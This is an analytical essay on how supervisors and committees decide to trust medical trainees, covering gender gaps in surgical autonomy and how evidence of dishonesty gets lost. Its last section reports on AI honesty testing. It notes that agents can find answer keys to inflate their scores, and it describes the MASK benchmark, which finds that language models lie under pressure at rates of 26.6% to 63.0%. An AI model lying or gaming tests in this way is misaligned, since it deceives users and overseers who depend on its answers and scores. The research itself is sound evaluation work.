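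A supervisor who has known a trainee for a year may trust her more because he has seen her do well, or because he likes her. *Exploring the Failed Implementation of an Entrustable Professional Activities-Based Curriculum*, a study of pediatric training, reports that personal sympathy and experience strongly influence trust. One supervisor in the study said that some residents who call are believed about everything and others about nothing. Either past performance or personal liking could explain that difference.

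*Faculty Entrustment of Students in the Core Clerkships* (Trowbridge, Ford and colleagues, 2019) compared 64 teachers in a nine-month longitudinal clerkship at one American medical school with 31 teachers in the same school's ordinary rotations of six or eight weeks. The teachers rated how far they trusted their students with 13 activities, from 0 (only with the teacher in the room) to 10 (alone, without contacting the teacher).

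The teachers in the longer clerkship gave higher ratings than those in the short rotations for 12 of the 13 tasks. The median rating for taking a history and examining a patient was 8.7, compared with 7.1 in the short rotations. But exam scores did not differ significantly between the 20 students in the longer clerkship and the 15 in the short rotations.

Trowbridge and colleagues think the teachers in the longer clerkship trusted students more because they knew them better, but they acknowledge other explanations. About 60% of those teachers worked in hospitals with 200 beds or fewer, where patients may have been less sick, while the other teachers all worked in a large hospital. Fewer than half of the invited teachers took part, and the exams didn't test whether students were honest or knew their limits.

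Even without these problems, higher trust wouldn't mean that the teachers in the longer clerkship judged students better. If the students were equally ready and the work was equally hard, those teachers may have been too generous, or the teachers in the short rotations too cautious. To find out, researchers would need to compare predictions about individual students with what those students then did. The table gives an invented example.

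| Resident | Consultations that need correction, per 100 | Predicted by a new supervisor | Predicted by one who has learned from experience | Predicted by one who has grown fond of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 16 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

The fond supervisor trusts the residents most but makes the worst predictions overall. The experienced supervisor trusts them no more on average than the new one does, but can tell which residents to trust. Someone who measured only average trust would therefore conclude that only the fond supervisor had benefited from knowing the residents.

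Time together doesn't guarantee good evidence either. General practice supervisors in *Patterns of direct observation and their impact during residency* (2018) relied heavily on watching residents when the occasion arose, but tensions within the supervisor, the resident or both often hindered this. One continuity clinic supervisor said, "I always see things in the room that surprise me." Supervisors and trainees may also give too much weight to similarity. A Dutch trainee found it easier to trust someone who worked the same way, and a Dutch supervisor sometimes distrusted trainees whose manner with patients differed from the supervisor's own, though they had made no medical error.

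A better study would randomly assign residents to supervisors, so that supervisors couldn't choose the ones they liked. After six months, three doctors would predict how each resident would handle her next 100 consultations: her supervisor, a doctor who had met her only once, and a doctor who had never met her but had studied recordings and notes of the work her supervisor had seen. Other doctors who didn't know her would then judge the consultations.

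If the supervisor and the doctor who studied the recordings both did better than the doctor who had met the resident only once, that would suggest the extra evidence helps. If the supervisor did worse than the doctor with the recordings, affection or stubbornness would be a likely reason. The supervisor might also do best, perhaps because the resident had told him about difficulties that the recordings didn't show.

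Reluctance to revise an opinion is harder to test, because a supervisor with more evidence should change their mind less. If a supervisor has seen a resident make five mistakes in 100 cases, another mistake raises the rate only from 5% to about 6%. For a supervisor who has seen four cases without a mistake, it raises the rate from zero to 20%. Researchers could show both supervisors the same new mistake, ask each for a new prediction, and see whose is closer to what the resident does next.

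Some of the 100 patients could be actors, who would know whether the resident had really done the examination she wrote down.

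## Operating-room records on autonomy by gender and race

Attending surgeons are usually in the operating room whatever they think of the resident, but they can choose who does the operating. Both doctors know afterwards who performed the decisive steps, and many programs ask them to record this for each operation. These records are the most direct evidence on autonomy, and there are enough of them to check whether surgeons give women less autonomy than men at the same stage of training.

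### The Zwisch scale and the SIMPL app

Most of these records use the Zwisch scale, the four-level autonomy scale in the SIMPL app. Researchers call the top two levels "meaningful autonomy". The right-hand column shows what each level looks like in a gallbladder removal.

| Level | Who leads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Show and tell | The surgeon operates and explains | The resident holds the camera |
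| Active help | The surgeon guides the resident through the steps | The surgeon tells her where to cut |
| Passive help | The resident leads and the surgeon assists | She decides where to cut and asks him to hold the tissue |
| Supervision only | The resident operates without help | He watches in case something goes wrong |

In SIMPL, raters choose the autonomy level that applied during more than half of the critical part of the operation. Unless that level was "show and tell", they rate performance on a five-level scale from critical deficiency to exceptional. They also record whether the case was in the easiest, middle or hardest third of similar cases. According to *Reliability test of a smartphone-based measurement tool*, residents should reach "passive help" and "practice ready" by the end of training.

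Filing a rating is voluntary, so the records leave out an unknown share of operations. Attendings and residents also rate autonomy differently. In 2026, *SIMPL data, complex procedures* reported that attendings thought final-year residents had meaningful autonomy in 46% of evaluations of weight-loss and upper digestive surgery, while the residents thought so in 39%.

### Charting an operation step by step

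A single rating does not show what changes during an operation. For *Fingerprints of Teaching Interactions*, Nieboer, Huiskes and colleagues (2021) filmed six supervisors in Groningen, the Netherlands, each guiding a different resident through a hip replacement. They divided the operation into ten steps, from the first cut to closing the skin, and noted every time a supervisor restricted what the resident could decide or do.

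They distinguished nine ways a supervisor restricts a resident. In the mildest, the supervisor looks or feels inside the wound to check progress while the resident waits. Stronger ones include suggesting the next move, dictating it, correcting the resident's hand and taking over. They charted these actions for each step of the operation, with darker shades for stronger restrictions, and called the chart a fingerprint.

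One supervisor took over permanently in the third step. The other five restricted the resident most in steps four to six, when the resident prepares the hip socket, fits the artificial cup and prepares the thigh bone. Mistakes in these steps are hard to undo. One orthopedic surgeon intervened 158 times with a fifth-year resident and redid part of the work on the socket himself, but he let the resident close the wound alone. The Zwisch scale would reduce this variation between steps to one level.

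Another supervisor intervened only 70 times with a fourth-year resident. The first surgeon may have been more controlling, or his resident may have been struggling. Nieboer and colleagues can't tell which, because they studied only one resident per supervisor. Filming and transcribing an operation also takes far longer than rating it on a phone, so the research on gender relies on coarser ratings of many more operations.

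### Comparing women's and men's autonomy

Shari Meyerson and colleagues collected ratings from seven thoracic surgery centers for *The Effect of Gender on Resident Autonomy in the Operating room* (2017), and later did a larger study of general surgery, *The effect of gender on operative autonomy in general surgery residents* (2019). Lane, Young and colleagues looked for the same gender gap in autonomy at a single Pennsylvania hospital in *Meaningful autonomy in general surgery training* (2020).

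The largest of these analyses is *Autonomy in the Operating Room* (2021), which used SIMPL ratings from 71 residency and fellowship programs. *Resident Operative Autonomy and Attending Verbal Feedback Differ* (Filiberto, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) used the SIMPL records in which the surgeon had also dictated feedback. Neurosurgeons have their own app, which divides each operation into opening, exposure, critical portion and closure. *Gender Differences in Operative Autonomy Using the Surgical Autonomy Program* (2024) analyzes that app's ratings from eight departments.

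Gurjit Sandhu's group uses a tool called OpTrust instead. A trained observer watches the operation and gives two scores from 1 to 4, one for how much the surgeon entrusts to the resident and one for how much the resident's behavior invites that trust. Thompson-Burdine, Sutzko and colleagues used OpTrust at the University of Michigan for *Impact of a resident's sex on intraoperative entrustment of surgery trainees* (2018). Baker, Evans and colleagues used it at four universities for *Multi-institutional study examining intraoperative entrustment and resident sex* (2025).

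| Study | Ratings | Adjusted for | Women's autonomy compared with men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Effect of Gender on Resident Autonomy in the Operating room* | 476 by surgeons | Nothing in the percentages shown | Meaningful in 30% of ratings, against 37% for men |
| *The effect of gender on operative autonomy in general surgery residents* | 8,900 operations, by surgeons | Year of training, difficulty of procedure and patient, surgeon's sex, program | Lower, most of all in the fourth year |
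| Lane and colleagues | 3,574 by surgeons | Year of training, case complexity, surgeon's gender and experience | No significant difference |
| *Autonomy in the Operating Room* | 39,621 by surgeons | Individual surgeon, level of training, procedure | 0.02 of a level lower |
| Filiberto and colleagues | 2,683 by surgeons | Nothing | No significant difference |
| *Gender Differences in Operative Autonomy Using the Surgical Autonomy Program* | 11,894 operations, by surgeons | Surgeon's gender, year of training, case difficulty, part of the operation, department | Odds of a higher level 19% lower |
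| Thompson-Burdine and colleagues | 223 operations, by observers | Nothing | 0.19 higher, not significant |
| Baker and colleagues | 337 operations, by observers | Grouping of the cases | No significant difference overall, but lower at one site |

Only six of the 33 residents in the thoracic study were women, so one or two of them could account for much of the gap. A simple test of 30% against 37% gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the reported 0.02 probably comes from comparing all four levels of the scale. Gender was still significant after adjustment for case difficulty and level of training. The gap was larger in the residents' own ratings, with women reporting meaningful autonomy in 19% of operations and men in 33%.

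### How large the gap is

A difference of 0.02 of an autonomy level is very small for one operation. It would arise if surgeons gave women one level less autonomy than men in two of every 100 operations and the same autonomy in the rest. Autonomy rose by 0.13 of a level with each level of training, so if a training level is one year, the gap equals about two months of training. In the hardest third of cases, the gap was 0.05, or nearly five months.

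*Autonomy in the Operating Room* argues that small differences may add up over thousands of procedures. At this rate, a woman who does 1,000 operations would have one level less autonomy in 20 of them. This seems a small difference, but it would matter more if most of those 20 were hard operations she rarely got to do.

In neurosurgery the gap looks larger. Women's odds of reaching a given level of autonomy are 19% lower than men's, so if men reach it in half of their operations, women reach it in about 45%. That is close to the effect of a hard case compared with an average one. But the ratings come from only 128 residents, 32 of them women, and the analysis apparently treats each resident's operations as unrelated. If so, the result is less certain than the number of operations suggests.

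An average can also hide large differences between programs. Suppose that seven of 71 equally large programs gave women 0.2 of a level less autonomy than men and the other 64 treated them equally. The average gap would be 0.02, but women in those seven programs would have one level less in every fifth operation. Baker and colleagues may have found a similar pattern, since men scored higher at one of their four sites. With four sites tested, chance alone would produce a difference as strong as the one in residents' scores at one or more sites about 3% of the time. Lane and colleagues may have studied a fair program.

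The gap in autonomy between male and female trainees also seems to develop during training. *Autonomy in the Operating Room* found no gap at the start and a growing one later. Perhaps surgeons come to trust women less as the stakes rise, or perhaps women get slightly less practice each year and fall slightly further behind. But surgeons could already be biased in the first year, when beginners of both sexes need so much help that there is little room for a gap.

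### Surgeons' reports and observers' scores

Trained observers found no overall difference between women and men, which is useful evidence because surgeons might not report their own behavior accurately. At Michigan, scores for how much surgeons entrusted to trainees averaged 2.54 for women and 2.35 for men. A rough calculation from these averages and the p-value puts the true difference between 0.05 in men's favor and 0.43 in women's. This is good evidence against a large gap at Michigan, but it can't rule out one as small as 0.02.

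Filiberto and colleagues suggest that surgeons may have behaved more fairly because they were being watched. That is possible, but only if being watched made them more generous to women in particular, which is more likely if they suspected the research was about gender. The small number of operations is a simpler explanation.

OpTrust also does not clearly separate trust from readiness. In *Faculty Entrustment and Resident Entrustability* (Millar, Matusko and colleagues, 2024), a study of 338 operations at four universities, the surgeon's score accounted for 94% of the variation in the resident's. A resident can hardly show she is ready to lead if the surgeon never lets her, and an observer who sees her leading will probably score both of them highly. So when both scores are low, OpTrust can't show whether the surgeon or the resident held back.

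In *Autonomy in the Operating Room*, women residents rated their own autonomy 0.07 of a level lower than men did, even when the surgeon had given the same rating. Women may be more modest about what they did. Or surgeons may overstate how much they let women do, in which case the real gap is larger than 0.02. Women don't always rate themselves lower, though. In the records that Filiberto and colleagues used, women reported "supervision only" in 10% of operations and men in 6%.

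### Patients in Veterans Affairs hospitals

According to *Why Not This Case?*, operating room nurses at Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, which treat American military veterans, note the level of supervision at the time of surgery. The record therefore doesn't depend on the attending's or the resident's opinion. *Patient inequities in affording surgical resident operative autonomy* (2023) used these records for 618,578 general and vascular operations between 2004 and 2019. The attending was the main surgeon in 25% of them, and the attending and resident operated together in 69%. In the remaining 6% the resident operated and the attending did not scrub in.

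Residents operated without a scrubbed attending on 6.3% of male patients and 5.3% of female patients. The researchers had expected the rate to be higher for women, because they had earlier found that residents operated alone more often on Black patients. These are raw rates, and men and women often need different operations, so the one-point difference may have nothing to do with how surgeons regard women.

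The finding about Black patients raises a question of fairness, since every resident must first operate alone on some patient. Neither result shows whether surgeons trust women residents or Black residents less. The VA categories are also coarse. A surgeon who moves from active to passive help has let the resident take the lead, but both operations may well be recorded as attending and resident together.

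### Residents' race and ethnicity

Studies that compare operative autonomy by the resident's own race are hard to find. Researchers have more often looked at case volume, the number of operations a resident takes part in. *Investigating racial/ethnic differences in procedure experience in obstetrics & gynecology trainees*, for example, covers the procedures that residents at one institution did. Two residents who each log 900 operations have had very different training if one led 450 and the other led 200.

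The same article cites research in which up to 24% of general surgery residents, and 70% of Black residents, reported discrimination based on race, ethnicity or religion. Some said they were evaluated by different standards. A surgeon who holds a Black resident to a higher standard might also let her lead operations less often, but these surveys didn't measure that.

If few trainees were Black, a gap in autonomy between them and other trainees would be hard to detect. For example, if 5% of the 1,927 trainees in *Autonomy in the Operating Room* were Black, there would be about 96 Black trainees across 71 programs, or one or two in each. Judging by the precision of the gender comparison, researchers could distinguish a gap from chance only if it were at least about 0.03 of a level, so they would usually miss one as small as the gap for women.

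### Four explanations

*The Effect of Gender on Resident Autonomy in the Operating room* concludes that there is a significant bias against women. Bias could explain the difference in autonomy in its data, but so could women getting different cases, asking to lead less often, or differing in skill.

Differences in case difficulty can't explain why women had less autonomy on average than men. In *Autonomy in the Operating Room*, surgeons put 22% of women's cases and 24% of men's in the hardest third. Residents get less autonomy in hard cases, so women's slightly easier mix should have raised their average. The analysis also compares women and men who worked with the same surgeon, so the gap can't come from women being paired with stricter surgeons. It doesn't include how often a resident and surgeon had operated together before. If men tend to work with the same surgeon repeatedly more than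 women do, they may have had more chance to earn that surgeon's trust.

Trust can also affect which cases residents get, because a surgeon who doubts a resident may give her an easier patient. But women don't consistently get easier cases. Baker and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to take part in difficult operations.

Surgeons respond to residents who seem eager to lead. *Surgeon and trainee perspectives on intraoperative education*, a 2025 review of 60 studies, quotes one surgeon who said, "If I have a sense that resident has confidence [they will do more]." Another watched the "cowboy or cowgirl" more closely. Zwisch scale ratings would be the same whether women ask to lead less often or surgeons see the same request as confidence in a man and overconfidence in a woman.

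The neurosurgery data help a little here, because the resident and surgeon agree before each case which part the resident will focus on. Women were about as likely as men to focus on the later parts, and still had less autonomy. That makes it less likely that women simply avoided the demanding work, but nobody recorded who proposed the plan. It is also unclear whether women's lower confidence causes their lower autonomy or results from it, according to *Gender Differences in Case Volume Among Ophthalmology Resident Graduates, 2014-2023*, which found that women did fewer operations than men.

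Skill is hard to rule out as an explanation for the gender gap in autonomy. Surgeons in *Autonomy in the Operating Room* rated women's performance 0.012 of a level lower than men's, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies that the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 0.026, so the performance gap could be as large as the autonomy gap, although the two scales aren't quite comparable. The two gaps differ more in the hardest cases, where women's autonomy was 0.05 lower than men's and their performance only 0.01 lower.

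Filiberto and colleagues compared autonomy with performance by subtracting one score from the other. On their scoring, women averaged 3.58 for autonomy and 3.25 for performance, while men averaged 3.56 and 3.17. They conclude that men got more autonomy relative to how well they operated. Surgeons would produce the same numbers if they rated women's performance generously, and the feedback they dictated about women was more positive. These records are fewer than 3% of the surgeons' ratings in the original data.

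The same surgeon rates both performance and autonomy, which can hide bias as well as create it. Suppose he rates every woman's performance 0.1 too low and gives her 0.1 less autonomy as a result. A researcher who adjusts for the performance ratings will find no gap in autonomy and may conclude that he is fair. *Autonomy in the Operating Room* left performance out of its main analysis for this sort of reason.

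Hoops, Heston and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by testing skill separately. In *Resident autonomy in the operating room*, they compared how much guidance residents at one institution needed during laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery with their results on standard laparoscopic exercises. According to the ophthalmology article's summary, women had less autonomy than men but the same measured skill. This is the best evidence against the idea that skill explains the gap, but the exercises don't test whether a resident can recognize an unexpected artery or decide when to stop.

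If the remaining gap reflects biased trust, men's distrust of women doesn't fully explain it. In the hardest cases in *Autonomy in the Operating Room*, women surgeons rated women residents' autonomy 0.14 of a level lower than men residents', while men surgeons rated it 0.03 lower, a nonsignificant difference. In easier cases, only men surgeons showed a significant gap, of 0.02. Women surgeons may share common assumptions about women, or they may have reasons these data don't record.

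### A comparison that could decide between them

In keyhole surgery, the camera films only the inside of the patient, so surgeons at another hospital could watch the stretches in which a resident was operating and score the resident's skill without knowing their gender. A program could also assign residents to cases at random and record, before each operation, which parts the resident asked to lead. Researchers could then see whether differences in skill, case assignment or requests to lead explain the gap in autonomy.

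| If the gap comes from | It should disappear when researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Case assignment | Residents assigned to cases at random |
| Asking to lead | Residents who asked to lead the same part |
| Skill | Residents with the same score from the filmed operations |
| Biased trust | None of these |

Even if the gender gap in autonomy disappeared among residents who asked for it equally often, surgeons could still be partly responsible for the gap, because women may stop asking after a few refusals. Similarly, women could have lower skill scores by their fourth year because surgeons gave them less practice in their second. A study would therefore have to follow residents from the start of their training.

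The study would also have to be large. Judging by the precision of the SIMPL analysis, researchers would need about 44,000 ratings for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.02, but only about 7,500 for the gap of 0.05 in the hardest cases. It would make sense to start with those cases, or in a program that already has a large gap.

An experiment could be much smaller. Researchers could show surgeons the same recording with either a man's or a woman's name on it and ask them to press a button when they would take over. If they pressed it earlier for the woman, her skill couldn't be the reason. But the surgeons would have no patient to protect, so researchers would still need to check real operations. The charts by Nieboer and colleagues could help by showing whether surgeons correct men after a visible mistake but women before anything has gone wrong, even when both operations get the same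 Zwisch rating.

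## Studies of committee decisions and everyday decisions

A surgeon who lets a resident lead an operation can take over again a minute later, but the clinical competency committee, through which a program makes its formal entrustment decisions, usually has to wait for its next meeting to reverse a decision. American programs must have such a committee, which their accreditor defines as at least three teaching faculty who review every resident's progress and advise the program director (quoted in Ekpenyong, Padmore and Hauer, *The Purpose, Structure, and Process of Clinical Competency Committees*).

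| | Attending on the ward | Competency committee |
|---|---|---|
| What it knows | This patient, the resident's report, and whatever the attending has seen of her before | Ratings and comments from many supervisors, exam scores, and members' own memories of her |
| How much time it has | Often seconds or minutes | Perhaps an hour of reading by one member, then 5 to 15 minutes of discussion |
| Cost of trusting her wrongly | One patient may come to harm tonight | Many patients may, if attendings rely on the decision |
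| Cost of doubting her wrongly | She loses one chance to work alone | Her training slows down, and the doubt stays on her record |
| When it can change its mind | At once | At the next meeting, often three to six months later |

How much harm a committee's mistake does depends on how much attendings rely on its decision. Suppose a committee wrongly clears a resident to do lumbar punctures alone, and she does two a week. She will do about 50 before the committee meets again in six months. But if each attending still decides whether to be in the room, the mistake may harm nobody.

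### Formal entrustment in Dutch obstetrics

Dutch programs in obstetrics and gynecology have made formal entrustment decisions since 2005, so they are a good place to find out whether attendings rely on such decisions. Over six years, each resident has to earn formal entrustment for 74 activities, such as performing a caesarean section or breaking bad news. *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (2018) is based on a survey of 54 program directors and interviews with 12 faculty members.

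All but one of the directors liked the system. Yet only 22 of the 54 thought a resident formally entrusted with everything in the curriculum was a competent gynecologist.

In daily work, the faculty members considered both formal status and their own judgment, but tended to prefer their own judgment. One described residents who had the paperwork while everyone still thought, "I do not trust this resident to be completely responsible for my patient." Another said that colleagues often let residents work independently without looking at the records. Formal status therefore didn't guarantee independence and wasn't always necessary for it. Some faculty members did treat it as decisive, including one who said that after all the faculty had agreed on a resident's level, they didn't reconsider it every night shift.

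Faculty members preferred informal trust because they could withdraw it immediately, whereas a formal decision felt final. They used formal entrustment more for feedback, and said it gave them a shared language for what a resident still had to work on. Formal status might be more useful if it expired after a year unless renewed, because attendings could then let it lapse without accusing the resident of doing anything wrong.

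The researchers didn't record which residents worked alone, so we don't know how often practice differed from the official record. They also didn't ask the residents, who have to work out whether that record or the attending on duty decides what they may do.

American emergency medicine programs also seem to give committees limited influence. In *Use of graded responsibility and common entrustment considerations*, 36 programs reported that only some of their residents may supervise junior residents. All 36 rated year of training as very or extremely important in deciding which residents may do so, and 20 rated the committee's recommendation that highly. Everyone on the ward knows a resident's year of training, although it reveals little about her as an individual.

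### Trusting a resident with a loved one

Some of the Dutch directors who thought that full entrustment wasn't enough said it lacked attention to things like communication and collaboration. But when all 54 directors picked the three factors that matter most in letting a resident do something independently, only ten chose the resident's performance on such nontechnical skills. The most common choice, picked by 44 directors, was colleagues' experience with the resident.

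American program directors gave rather different reasons when asked whether they would trust a resident with their own care or a loved one's. *It's a matter of trust* (Yoon, Kurzweil and colleagues, 2020) studied graduates of the American military's medical school who were finishing their first year of residency. Their program directors answered yes, no or not sure for each graduate, and wrote down why. The reasons fell into five themes: personal, interpersonal, knowledge, competence and developmental. Directors frequently cited personal and interpersonal qualities, which Yoon and colleagues contrast with the clinical and knowledge tests that medical schools rely on.

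Some of the difference between the two surveys may come from the wording. "Perform an activity independently" makes people think of a procedure such as a caesarean section, while "care for a loved one" makes them think of someone sitting by their mother's bed. The second question is useful because it makes the director imagine being vulnerable, and vulnerability is central to most definitions of trust. But a director might want a kind doctor for his mother and still not want that doctor treating her unsupervised at night. He might also answer "no" about a very good resident only because she has been a doctor for one year.

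Yoon and colleagues also compared the answers with the students' medical school records. Members of Alpha Omega Alpha, an honor society, got a "yes" more often than other graduates. Students referred to a committee for remediation did not get significantly more "no" answers. Perhaps they had improved, or the problems that led to the referral weren't the ones that worry a program director. The comparison could also have missed a real link if few students had been referred.

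### Looking for trouble

In 2013, Hauer, Chesluk and colleagues interviewed 34 program directors at five public institutions in California about how they review residents (*Reviewing residents' competence*, 2015). Most reviews were meant to find struggling residents. Directors relied on red-flag alerts and what people told them informally. Few programs tracked every resident's development, partly because the information was hard to collect and combine in time. The directors thought their reviews worked well enough for struggling residents but perhaps not for the others.

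*Implementing Competence Committees on a National Scale* describes Canada's official model, in which committees are supposed to support every trainee's development. But Curtis, Kassam and colleagues (2023), in *Competence committees decision-making; an interplay of data, group orientation, and intangible impressions*, observed two Canadian committees and found that they mostly looked for problems. One member called the committee "a bit of a screening for trouble". Of 28 reviews, only five led to an in-depth discussion. Reviews of weaker trainees took 13 minutes on average, and the others took about five.

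A committee may need only five minutes to discuss a resident if someone has read the file properly. *Influence of Clinical Competency Committee Review Process on Summative Resident Assessment Decisions* (2018) covers 155 committee members at 14 American pediatric programs. The main reviewer typically spent an hour on each resident, and 95% of members read the written end-of-rotation comments. At eight of the programs, though, only one member normally read a resident's file before the meeting. Three programs had more members read the file if there were already concerns about the resident. That is a sensible way to understand a known problem, but a problem missed by the only reader may get no further attention.

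The assessments that committees review make problems easy to miss. *An Analysis of Written and Numeric Scores in End-of-Rotation Forms* (Anderson, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier single-institution studies which found that both grades and comments on these forms lean positive. In Canada, residents usually choose when to ask for a rating. A member of one committee that Curtis and colleagues observed said that trainees used to ask for the form only after a supervisor praised their work. This member worried more about trainees with only high scores, because they might be avoiding difficult cases.

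This matters particularly for discernment of limits, which the committee members interviewed by Schumacher and colleagues considered very important. A resident who should have phoned for help at 3am and didn't is unlikely to ask for a rating of that decision.

### How evidence of dishonesty gets lost

A committee can consider a made-up examination finding only if somebody discovers and reports it. In *Silent Witnesses*, Ziring, Frankel and colleagues (2018) asked faculty at four American and Canadian medical schools what keeps them from reporting lapses in professionalism by students, rather than residents. Faculty members suggested barriers, and 83 of them rated the final list of 55 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of the statements.

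| Barrier to reporting | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I didn't witness the event myself | 3.88 |
| I don't know whether this is a pattern | 3.79 |
| It is easier to warn the student directly | 3.67 |
| A report could harm the student's career | 3.65 |
| The student might give me a poor evaluation | 2.67 |
| It isn't my responsibility | 1.83 |

Most of these faculty members evidently accepted that reporting was their job, but they worried more about being unfair to the student on thin evidence. That is a decent motive, but if each supervisor keeps quiet because he doesn't know whether a lapse is part of a pattern, the committee can't find out either. Private warnings have the same drawback. If four attendings each catch a trainee in one lie and only warn her, each will treat the lie as her first.

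Suppose a resident fabricates a finding four times in six months, each time with a different attending. Each attending has a 25% chance of discovering the fabrication and, if he does, a 50% chance of reporting it. The committee then has a 41% chance of seeing at least one report, but only an 8% chance of seeing two or more. The numbers are hypothetical, but the example illustrates why it can be a mistake to wait for a second report before taking the first seriously.

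Committee members worry about taking a single report too seriously. One told Curtis and colleagues about a trainee whose progress looked fine except for one comment. The committee discussed the comment at length, and the member was concerned that it would carry too much weight. That would be a fair worry about a comment on untidy notes, because many people see a resident's notes and others would have complained. It is less convincing for a comment about dishonesty, because most people who work with a dishonest resident won't notice the dishonesty.

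Some reviewers do respond to concerns that reach them. In *A Signal Through the Noise*, Odorizzi, Cheung and colleagues (2020) gave made-up files on 12 residents, half of them on track, to 25 Canadian program directors and senior faculty in emergency medicine. Reviewers saw little or no need to intervene in 92% of their judgments of on-track residents when the file contained no concern about professionalism, and in about 60% when it contained one. The concern made almost no difference for residents who were already behind.

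So in most cases the reviewers saw little need to act on a concern about an otherwise good resident. But because professionalism covers much more than honesty, the result doesn't show what they would do about invented findings. They also worked alone, so no colleague could confirm the concern.

Evidence can also reach a committee through conversation instead of a written report. In *Some assembly required*, Pack, Lingard and colleagues (2019) observed ten committee meetings in four Canadian programs, covering about 100 decisions. Members said they should rely on the documents and ignore rumor and personal knowledge. But when the documents were missing or contradictory, members used what they personally knew about the resident and came to value it.

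This may be how a committee learns of a lie that nobody recorded on a form. But the committee also hears gossip this way, and a resident can't easily answer a remark that isn't in her file. Even a written concern can be hard to overcome. A member of one of the Calgary committees said a minor flag tends to stay with a trainee for at least a year or two.

### Can a group correct its members?

Supporters of committees argue that a single attending may be too harsh, may be too fond of the resident, or may have happened to see unrepresentative work, and that these errors cancel out when several people decide together. Critics reply that the members all read the same skewed ratings, so the resulting errors do not cancel out.

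A majority vote helps less when committee members make the same mistakes. If five members each judge 70% of residents correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. Suppose instead that misleading files cause all five to misjudge 20% of residents, and that each member independently judges 87.5% of the rest correctly. Each member still judges 70% of residents correctly overall, but the majority is now right about 79% of the time. Adding members can't raise that above 80%, but one attending who tells the committee what the files leave out might.

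Discussion apparently corrected a judgment in at least one of the observed meetings. A committee member told Curtis et al. that a colleague had presented a trainee too favorably, and that the others discussed the data and voted the proposal down. The member thought the others were probably right. In general, though, members said that discussion rarely changed their opinion of a trainee's competence and mostly gave them clearer grounds for a decision.

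Groups can also share a bias. Pack and colleagues describe Alex, a popular junior trainee with excellent ratings who scored in the 15th percentile on a national exam. (They based Alex on a real case but changed the details.) Scores below the 25th percentile normally led to extra help, but this time the committee asked whether the exam was a good measure at all. Members pointed out that they didn't know whom Alex had been compared with or what score to expect at that stage, and they put off the decision until they had better data.

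Those questions were reasonable, but they applied equally to every earlier trainee whose score had led to extra help. The committee asked them when the score contradicted its good opinion of someone. In the same study, another resident passed without discussion after the reviewer reported average ratings and said the comments were all positive, giving no examples. If committees mostly question evidence that surprises them, they will catch some errors but miss others that fit their expectations.

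The recommendation also seems to depend on who reads the file. In the pediatric study, committee members who had taken part in more rounds of reviews recommended less responsibility for residents, as did members who reviewed more residents in a round. They may have learned what to look for, or been short of time and therefore cautious. The study had no independent measure of how good the residents were, so it can't show whether the stricter members were right.

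A committee could test some of this with little extra work. Two members would read each file separately and write down their recommendations before the meeting, and the program would keep both recommendations. If the two often disagreed, one reader per file wouldn't be enough. If they nearly always agreed but attendings on the wards kept being surprised by the residents, the problem would more likely be in the files.

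### When the decision counts for the trainee

*Medical students' perspectives on entrustment decision making* (Caro Monroig, Chen and colleagues, 2021) analyzed eight focus groups with 27 students in a pilot program that used entrustment decisions to move students through medical school and into residency. The students described telling supervisors about the limits of their knowledge, asking for feedback and looking for chances to learn, even though they had an obvious reason to look good when their advancement depended on these decisions.

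The students said that long relationships with supervisors made this easier, because they felt comfortable asking for help. That fits the Calgary committee member's story about trainees who asked for a form only after being praised. A student who will work with the same doctor for months has little to gain from hiding a weakness the doctor will see anyway, while a resident who needs a set number of good ratings can ask for them only when she has done well. But the students had joined an unusual pilot, and people who hide their weaknesses may not admit it in a focus group.

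The students also pushed supervisors to reconsider assessments when they thought it appropriate. Some were probably right, since a supervisor may have missed a student's best work or still be judging the student by a bad first week. Others may just have been persuasive. If a supervisor changes a 3 to a 4 afterward without saying why, a committee reading the score months later can't tell whether the student deserved it or was just persuasive.

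## Tests of honesty and awareness of limits in AI systems

A person who gives an AI system a long task and reads the result afterwards is in much the same position as an attending physician who hears in the morning about a trainee's overnight work. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails.

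Kennedy's four dimensions of trust (knowledge and skill, truthfulness, discernment of limits and conscientiousness) are useful for testing AI systems only where a tester can tie them to observable behavior. Without first deciding whether a model has a character, a tester can check whether it gives the same answer with and without pressure, how often it is right when it states high confidence, and whether it follows a task's rules when breaking them would be easier.

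Knowledge and skill seem the simplest to test, since a tester can set questions with known answers and count the correct answers. But an AI agent can get a question right by finding the answer key, so the score's reliability as a measure of skill depends on how well the tester checks for shortcuts.

### What a model holds true and what it says

A false statement can come from ignorance or from dishonesty. A resident who wrongly reports a clear chest may have missed an abnormal sound, or may never have listened. Many supposed tests of honesty in AI only count false statements, so a model that knows more looks more honest.

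*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy, using 1,500 test cases. Each case concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The testers put the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful and record what it says. They also ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second model then identifies the position each answer takes, and a program compares them.

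| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | How MASK counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% every time | Above 5% | Honest |
| Above 5% every time | Below 5% | Lie |
| Above 5% every time | "Estimates vary" | Evasive |
| Below 5% every time | Below 5% | Honest, though inaccurate |
| Sometimes above, sometimes below | Either | No belief, so no lie |

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lie rates they list, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest, at 26.6%, and xAI's Grok 2 the highest, at 63.0%. They labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. After each answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they also removed the pressure and asked it whether the answer had been true. Its replies matched the test's result in 83.6% of cases, which is decent evidence that most of these "lies" weren't simple confusion.

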